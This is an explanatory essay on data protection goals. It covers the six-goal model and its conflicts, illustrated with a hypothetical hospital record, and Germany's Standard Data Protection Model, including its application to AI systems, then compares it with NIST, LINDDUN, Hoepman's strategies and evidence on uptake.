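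A balance also depends on who is judging it. In 2012 Zwingelberg and Hansen wanted designers to take the perspective of every party, including the controller, the individual and third parties, to find out what each needs. In Stockholm, Hansen put the individual's perspective first. The two positions are compatible if designers listen to everyone and then judge the result by its effect on the people whose data the system holds. Without such a rule, the controller would probably choose the balance that suits it best, since it pays for the system.

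### An illustration: one hospital record

In a hypothetical hospital with 3,000 staff, the 15 who are treating a particular patient can open her electronic record.

One night she arrives unconscious, and the doctor on duty is not one of the 15. If the hospital put confidentiality above everything else, he could not open her record and might give her a drug she is allergic to. It could instead maximize availability, but then all 3,000 staff could read her record on any day. The hospital chooses emergency access. The doctor types in a reason and can then see her allergies, medication and main diagnoses for 12 hours, and a reviewer checks the entry the next morning. A nosy colleague could still type in a false reason, and the reviewer would find out too late to stop it. The hospital could require a second person to approve each request, but at three in the morning that might take too long to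 save the patient.

When she recovers, she reads her record and finds a diagnosis of alcohol dependence, which she disputes. If the hospital put integrity above everything else, the entry would stay and every later doctor would read it. Full intervenability would let her delete the entry herself, but she could also delete a correct one that the next doctor needs. The hospital marks the diagnosis as disputed, adds her statement beside it and asks a second doctor to review it. If he agrees with her, the hospital replaces the entry with a dated and signed correction and moves the old version to an archive that few people can open. She may object that the false diagnosis still exists. The hospital will answer that it must be able to explain the treatment it gave while it believed the entry. Zwingelberg and Hansen describe the same conflict for any archive that has to be complete, where full integrity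 rules out erasing anything.

She also wants to know who has read her record, so the hospital shows her its access log. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *What is Privacy by Design?* (2021), an explainer that draws on the 2015 paper, points out that such logs create new data about patients and staff, and that an entry showing that a psychiatrist opened the record is highly sensitive by itself. The patient's sister knows her password and can learn about the psychiatrist from the log without opening any medical notes. Combined with other patients' logs, the entries also show when each nurse was working and with which patients.

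Full unlinkability would mean keeping no log, so nobody could check the night doctor's reason, while full transparency would let anyone read the entire log. The hospital keeps the log separate from the medical records, forbids managers to use it to judge staff, and deletes entries after a fixed period. It is also considering replacing staff names with pseudonyms that only an auditor can resolve. This would protect the nurses, but the patient could no longer see that her former husband, who works in radiology, had looked her up, which may be what she wanted to know. Hansen's preference for the individual's perspective doesn't resolve this conflict, because the nurses are individuals too, and the log contains their data as well as the patient's.

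### Whether the pairs are true opposites

The goals as Hansen and colleagues define them are mostly not opposites, although their extremes are. Integrity forbids only unauthorised or undetected changes, which is much less strict than the extreme in the table, "no changes to data". The hospital's signed correction is neither unauthorised nor undetected, so it does not breach integrity.

Confidentiality and availability are also compatible once it is clear who should have access. Confidentiality requires that only authorised people can open a record, and availability, if it applies to the same group, requires that all of them can. A system that admits exactly that group satisfies both goals completely. Zwingelberg and Hansen make much the same point when they describe confidentiality as "guaranteed non-availability" for unauthorised parties. The 2015 definition of availability, under which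 access is "always granted", obscures this because it doesn't specify who gets access.

Two sources of conflict remain. First, people may disagree about who belongs in A, as they would about the night doctor. Second, no real system admits exactly the right people. A stricter login keeps out more intruders, but also more doctors who have forgotten a password. According to Rost's summary of the 2018 journal issue, Jensen later came to the related conclusion that authorisation is central to enforcing data protection effectively.

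Unlinkability and transparency come closest to a real opposition. The definition of transparency requires that people can reconstruct the processing, and reconstructing what happened to one patient's record takes a log that connects her to the people who opened it. Restricting the log to authorised readers limits the damage but does not remove the links. An organisation can still explain its procedures in general without linking anybody's data, so "no disclosure of process" is a strange thing to put at the unlinkability end.

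The star also leaves out how the goals depend on one another. Hansen said in Stockholm that intervenability works best with sufficient transparency. The patient could dispute the diagnosis only because she could read it. A lack of transparency may itself be a reason to intervene, but even then people need to know that they can. Transparency needs integrity, because a log that staff can secretly alter is worse than no log. Unlinkability can hinder intervenability. If the hospital has properly anonymised the patient's data for a research project, it can no longer find her entry to correct it.

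The techniques listed for each goal in the 2015 slides overlap too. Access control appears under confidentiality, integrity and unlinkability, and data minimisation is another term for both confidentiality and unlinkability. A designer who adjusts one pair of goals therefore cannot assume that the other two pairs will stay the same.

Researchers knew about such dependencies long before 2015. Hansen cited Wolf and Pfitzmann's *Properties of protection goals and their integration into a user interface* (2000) as an example, and remarked that such research often added or derived many further goals. The pairs helped Rost avoid that, since a new goal would need an opposite. This keeps the list short, but the neatness of the pairs is weak evidence that the list is complete.

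The goals can also be arranged in other ways. Pfitzmann (2006) sorted protection goals in a table by the type of threat and by whether they protect the content of a communication or its circumstances. In the 2018 journal issue, Rost examined hierarchies as well as pairs and suggested that different types of organisation have different leading goals. Pohle, in the same issue, suggested that the leading goal changes with the phase of processing. This fits the hospital quite well, because availability matters most while the patient is unconscious and intervenability matters more once she has read her record.

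## How regulators, standards bodies and researchers have used the goals

### The Standard Data Protection Model

People use the goals mostly through the Standard Data Protection Model (SDM), which Rost's working group maintains for the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities. An organisation can use the SDM to design a system, and an inspector can later check the system against it.

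The Datenschutzkonferenz requires the controller to settle the purpose and the legal basis before applying the SDM, but the method includes no check on whether the controller has settled them correctly.

The authorities went through the GDPR and picked out the duties that an organisation can meet by technical or organisational means. They found 23 central ones and added two for particular situations, managing consent and carrying out a supervisory authority's orders. They then assigned these duties to goals, for example:

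| Duty under the GDPR | Goal in the SDM |
|---|---|
| Use data only for the purpose it was collected for | Unlinkability |
| Keep data accurate | Integrity |
| Avoid errors and discrimination in profiling | Integrity |
| Be able to prove compliance | Transparency |
| Correct, erase or hand over data on request | Intervenability |
| Stop storing identifiable data when the purpose no longer needs it | Data minimisation |
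| Set privacy-friendly defaults | Data minimisation and intervenability |
| Keep systems working under heavy load | Availability, integrity and confidentiality |

Intervenability corresponds to 11 of the 25 legal duties, the most of any goal, although it has received the least research. Unlinkability corresponds to only one, purpose limitation. The number of duties is a poor measure of a goal's importance.

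The authorities say the goals completely cover the GDPR's central requirements, but some requirements fit their assigned goals only loosely. For example, the 2015 definition of integrity is about tampering, but a scoring program can discriminate without being tampered with. The authorities have widened integrity to include such discrimination, and they mention cleaning an AI system's training data as a safeguard. They found no single goal for the duty to keep testing whether safeguards work, so they treat it as a recurring process that covers all the goals.

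The SDM links each goal to typical measures. Suppose a town plans an online system for parking permits. Purpose limitation falls under unlinkability, for which the measures include closing unneeded interfaces and giving people a different pseudonym for each purpose. The town might therefore block the connection between the permit system and its library's records. The duty to correct data falls under intervenability, so the system needs data fields for objections, blocking flags and counterstatements. Accountability falls under transparency, so the town documents its data flows and logs access. An inspector can then compare the required measures with those in place.

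The working group arranges the whole method as a box so that users can search for measures systematically. Rost (2022), in *Neues vom Standard-Datenschutzmodell* ("News of the Standard Data Protection Model"), describes the box's three sides as seven goals, three levels of processing (the business process, the staff and their software, and the IT infrastructure), and either four phases or nine operations in the life of the data. The user looks for suitable measures in each of the resulting 84 or 189 combinations. The catalogue had 362 measures at the time.

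### Risk in the SDM

The SDM borrows much of its procedure from IT-Grundschutz, the baseline security method of the BSI, but it treats risk differently. In IT-Grundschutz, an organisation can rate its need for availability "normal" and for confidentiality "very high". Rost (2025), in *Wie viel IT-Grundschutz „steckt“ im SDM?* ("How Much IT-Grundschutz Is in the SDM?"), explains that the SDM gives the processing as a whole a single rating, "normal" or "high", which applies to every goal. A controller therefore can't neglect transparency by rating it unimportant. But the town may have to pay for strong availability measures even when the only serious danger is a leak.

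Rost gives a rule of thumb for rating the risk, based on a list of warning signs from the European authorities. The risk is high if at least two apply to the processing, and sometimes one is enough. When the risk is high, the organisation must also protect its safeguards. A log, for instance, needs its own encryption, backup copies and deletion dates. If the remaining risk is too great, the processing must not take place. At least in theory, this stops companies from accepting risks on other people's behalf, which Hansen had warned against.

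Some conflicts with security have practical solutions. A security team wants to keep old backups in case a system fails, while data protection law may require the organisation to delete a person's data from them. Rost says the organisation can do this even with write-once media, by copying everything except the records to be deleted to a new medium. This may be expensive. Encryption is a harder case because it keeps outsiders away from the data but doesn't stop an organisation that holds the key from misusing the data. For that, Rost recommends separating databases, systems and staff roles, and checking that the separation works.

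### Data minimisation as the seventh goal

In the 2015 paper, data minimisation is part of unlinkability, but the SDM lists it as a separate goal. In its trial version, the Datenschutzkonferenz called data minimisation the "fundamental" goal and the other six "elementary". The six describe how an organisation should carry out processing already found permissible. Data minimisation determines how much processing there should be, and therefore how much the other goals have to be applied to.

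If the town doesn't ask permit holders for their dates of birth, it has none to encrypt, back up, correct or disclose on request. Unlinkability alone would not have led the town to stop asking, since the town could keep the dates in a separate database and never join them to anything.

The GDPR also has separate principles for purpose limitation and data minimisation, so the seventh goal makes it easier to map the law onto the model. But it breaks the symmetry of the six-pointed star, because data minimisation has no opposing goal. Version 3.1 drops the two ranks and puts data minimisation first in a single list of seven goals. In his 2025 slides, however, Rost ranks only the original six for public administration, companies and research institutes.

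### The SDM's versions and its debt to the 2015 paper

At their conference on 9 and 10 November 2016, the German authorities voted unanimously, with Bavaria abstaining, to take note of version 1.0, a trial version. They revised the text in April 2018, a month before the GDPR applied, and again in 2019 and 2022. They adopted version 3.1 on 14 May 2024. Rost lists a version 3.1a and the start of a larger modernisation for 2025.

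The trial version also replaced the word *Schutzziel* ("protection goal") with a new one, *Gewährleistungsziel* ("assurance goal"). The Datenschutzkonferenz gave three reasons. First, technical and organisational measures have to assure the properties that the goals describe. Second, the new word recalls the Constitutional Court's 2008 judgment. Third, it avoids the impression that the authorities were lengthening the lists of protection goals in state law, which their own officials had complained about, without the legislature's approval.

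There is little evidence that the SDM puts the 2015 paper into practice. Rost's list of milestones doesn't include that paper. It does include his 2009 article with Pfitzmann, the authorities' endorsement of the goals in 2010 and, in 2012, both an attempt to link goals to measures on the model of IT-Grundschutz and the founding of the SDM working group. The trial version has 11 named authors, including Rost and Bock but not Hansen or Jensen.

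The paper and the SDM therefore seem to have developed from the same earlier work, rather than one from the other. Both took from it the six goals and the practice of attaching safeguards to them. They also share some safeguards, such as a single point of contact for the people concerned, but this doesn't show which text came first, because Hansen and Rost worked in the same office. The SDM departed from the paper by moving data minimisation out of unlinkability.

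Rost also writes in his list that Pfitzmann, one of the scheme's two originators, advised the court in 2007 while it was preparing the case it decided in 2008. Pfitzmann stressed that protection goals have to be weighed against one another, according to Rost. The judgment was therefore not quite an independent endorsement of the goals.

### The goals applied to AI

The Datenschutzkonferenz's guidance *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (June 2025) applies the seven goals to AI systems. It is mainly for manufacturers and developers. An organisation that buys an AI system is usually responsible for how it uses the system, but it can comply with the law only if the developer has made that possible.

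The authorities divide the life of an AI system into four phases:

1. Design, which includes choosing and collecting the data.
2. Development, in which the developer prepares the data and trains and validates the model.
3. Introduction, which covers installation, settings and updates.
4. Operation and monitoring.

For transparency in the design phase, they recommend "datasheets for datasets", a standard way of documenting training data. A datasheet records what the data consists of, where it came from, whom it concerns, and when, how and for what purpose it was collected. The developer has to update it whenever the dataset changes.

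The datasheet also helps with unlinkability, which the guidance defines as not collecting or using personal data for any purpose other than the specified one. If a hospital collected X-rays to treat patients and a developer wants to train a model on them, the datasheet records the original purpose and somebody has to justify the new one. A more direct measure is to remove the link between the data and individuals, which the authorities want developers to do before training, at the latest, if the model doesn't require that link. They also ask developers to consider whether synthetic or anonymised data would be enough.

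Intervenability is more difficult. The controller must be able to correct or erase data and carry out official orders at any time, from collection to deletion. Suppose a language model was trained on an old web page stating that a man was convicted of fraud, when he was acquitted. The developer can quickly delete the page from the training data, but the model may still generate the claim. In a later resolution on adapting the GDPR to AI, the Datenschutzkonferenz acknowledged that correction or erasure might in some cases take disproportionate effort, such as retraining the whole model. It asked EU lawmakers to examine whether people could get equivalent protection in another way. A filter that blocks the claim might provide it, though the man would have to trust that the filter works for every wording of the question.

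The ULD is also helping the state's court of auditors write an audit guide for AI. According to the ULD, the guide links risk ratings to five of the six goals, as well as to effectiveness and value for money. The sixth goal, transparency, is listed among the general requirements, alongside fairness and human control.

### Spain, ENISA and ISO

Outside Germany, the goals have served more as a vocabulary than as an audit method. The Spanish data protection authority's 2019 guide to privacy by design adds unlinkability, transparency and control to the three security goals. "Control" is the guide's term for intervenability, and is probably easier to understand for readers unfamiliar with the German debate. For the design work, the guide uses the eight strategies of the Dutch computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman.

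ENISA's 2022 report on data protection engineering, to which Hansen and Jensen contributed, has a chapter on tools for transparency, intervenability and user control. Most of the report, though, covers techniques such as anonymisation and encryption.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) held a study period on privacy engineering in 2015, and PRIPARE, a European research project, summarised the paper's six goals for it soon after the workshop. This work led to ISO/IEC TR 27550, a technical report published in 2019 that describes how to fit privacy engineering into the life cycle of a system. It presents the six goals as one possible set of objectives and those of NIST, the US standards institute, as another. ISO technical reports inform and advise but set no requirements, so companies don't have to adopt the goals to comply with this one.

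The SDM itself has hardly spread outside Germany. In late 2024 the German authorities told their working group to translate it into English and present it at European level. The ULD reported that the group had started most of its tasks in 2025 but was leaving the European presentation until it had finished the others.

### Three alternatives

NIST set out three objectives in 2017, to sit beside confidentiality, integrity and availability:

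- **Predictability** means that people and operators can make reliable assumptions about how a system processes data.
- **Manageability** means that operators can administer data in detail, including changing it, deleting it and disclosing only parts of it.
- **Disassociability** means that the system processes data without associating it with people or devices beyond what it needs to operate.

NIST's privacy engineering objectives of predictability, manageability and disassociability resemble transparency, intervenability and unlinkability, but disassociability can call for more than unlinkability does. For example, a bike-hire company that records every journey needs to know who has a bike until the rider returns it. After that, disassociability calls for the company to cut the link between rider and journey, unless it still needs the link to run the service. Unlinkability as defined in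 2015 allows the company to keep the link as long as it uses the journeys for the same purpose. Data minimisation, the seventh goal in the Standard Data Protection Model (SDM), removes much of this difference.

Predictability also adds something to transparency. If the company announces on page 40 of its policy that it will send journey records to insurers, the processing may be transparent, but it will still surprise most riders. Manageability, however, concerns what the operator can do. Unlike intervenability, it does not by itself give riders a say or allow the supervisory authority to intervene.

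LINDDUN, which Porcedda merged with the goals, is a method for finding threats. Its current threat categories are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance. The older version listed only unawareness in the sixth category, and the current one explicitly adds the inability to intervene.

LINDDUN's most useful addition is probably detecting, which means learning that data about somebody exists without reading it. If an addiction clinic's website answers a sign-up attempt with "this address already has an account", anyone who types in a colleague's address can learn that he is a patient without opening his file. A designer could treat this as a confidentiality problem, but might not think of it without the separate category. LINDDUN is less useful for handling conflicts between goals, and it has no category for a record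 that is missing when a doctor needs it.

Hoepman's eight strategies are instructions. Four concern the data: minimise it, separate it, abstract it (keep less detail) and hide it. The other four concern the organisation: inform people, give them control, enforce a privacy policy and demonstrate compliance. A designer starting a new system will find "separate" easier to act on than "unlinkability". "Enforce" and "demonstrate" also make the organisation's duties clearer than they are in the 2015 paper, where accountability is another word for transparency. But the strategies don't specify when the designer has done enough, and none of them is about keeping data correct or available.

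A team could combine the methods by using LINDDUN to find the threats, Hoepman's strategies to think of remedies, and the six goals to check how the remedies affect everything else. The goals are most useful for the last step because they include availability and integrity alongside the privacy goals. For example, a team that hides and separates data also needs to check that a doctor on night duty can still open a patient's record.

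### Evidence of use and usefulness

The council that coordinates IT between Germany's federal and state governments recommended the SDM to public administration in March 2020. The Catholic and Protestant churches' data protection supervisors use a slightly adapted version. Under IT-Grundschutz, an organisation that doesn't apply the SDM should document its reasons.

Actual use is much lower. Rost guessed in 2025 that a few tens of thousands of German organisations apply the SDM, out of about four million, and that IT-Grundschutz has about 20 times as many users. These figures are very rough. The four million came from a chatbot, and his other estimates are inconsistent, since he put IT-Grundschutz at 250,000 to 280,000 users and a twentieth of that is only 12,500 to 14,000. He also thinks many smaller organisations and private companies use the SDM selectively or only for orientation.

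The best available evidence on use of the SDM is a weak survey from the summer of 2022. Rost received 71 replies after advertising it in a newsletter with 2,206 subscribers and in an online forum. Nothing stopped people from answering twice, and he described the results as a first qualitative impression. About a quarter of respondents were using the SDM, testing it or planning to use it, from which he estimated some 500 users among the subscribers. That estimate is probably too high, since people who use a method are more likely to answer questions about it.

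People who liked the Standard Data Protection Model (SDM) praised its structure, logic and guidance, and said they could combine it with other methods. Those who didn't use it found it too demanding and remote from practice, preferred another model, or doubted its benefit. Most users worked in public authorities. Rost had expected technical staff to be especially interested, but they weren't, which is a problem for a scheme meant to give engineers and lawyers a common language.

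The working group has since tried to find out why people use the SDM too little. The ULD reports that the group found the SDM to be a very good model for translating between legal and practical requirements, but not a step-by-step method for auditing. Experienced data protection officers can build their own procedure from it, while those with less experience and only a few hours a week want to be guided through the work. The group is therefore planning a special edition under the motto "from model to method". It also intends to write measures as standard sentence patterns so that software can eventually do more of the checking.

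This explanation is plausible and fits the complaints in the survey. But it comes from the people who maintain the SDM, and they had another explanation available that is less flattering to organisations. Rost argues that many organisations treat data protection as a small addition to IT security because this avoids a conflict with their own interests. If he is right, a manual that is easier to use will help only those that already want to do the work.

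This evidence covers how many people use the goals and whether they like them, but it doesn't show that the goals lead to better systems. The research that builds on the goals doesn't show this either. Meis and Heisel, Porcedda, and Herrmann all did such research, but none of them compared designers who had the six goals with designers who did not.

Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask several teams to design the same patient-record system, giving some teams the six goals, some Hoepman's strategies and some only the text of the GDPR. Auditors who didn't know what each team had been given could then count the legal duties each design missed and check whether the night doctor could open the records.
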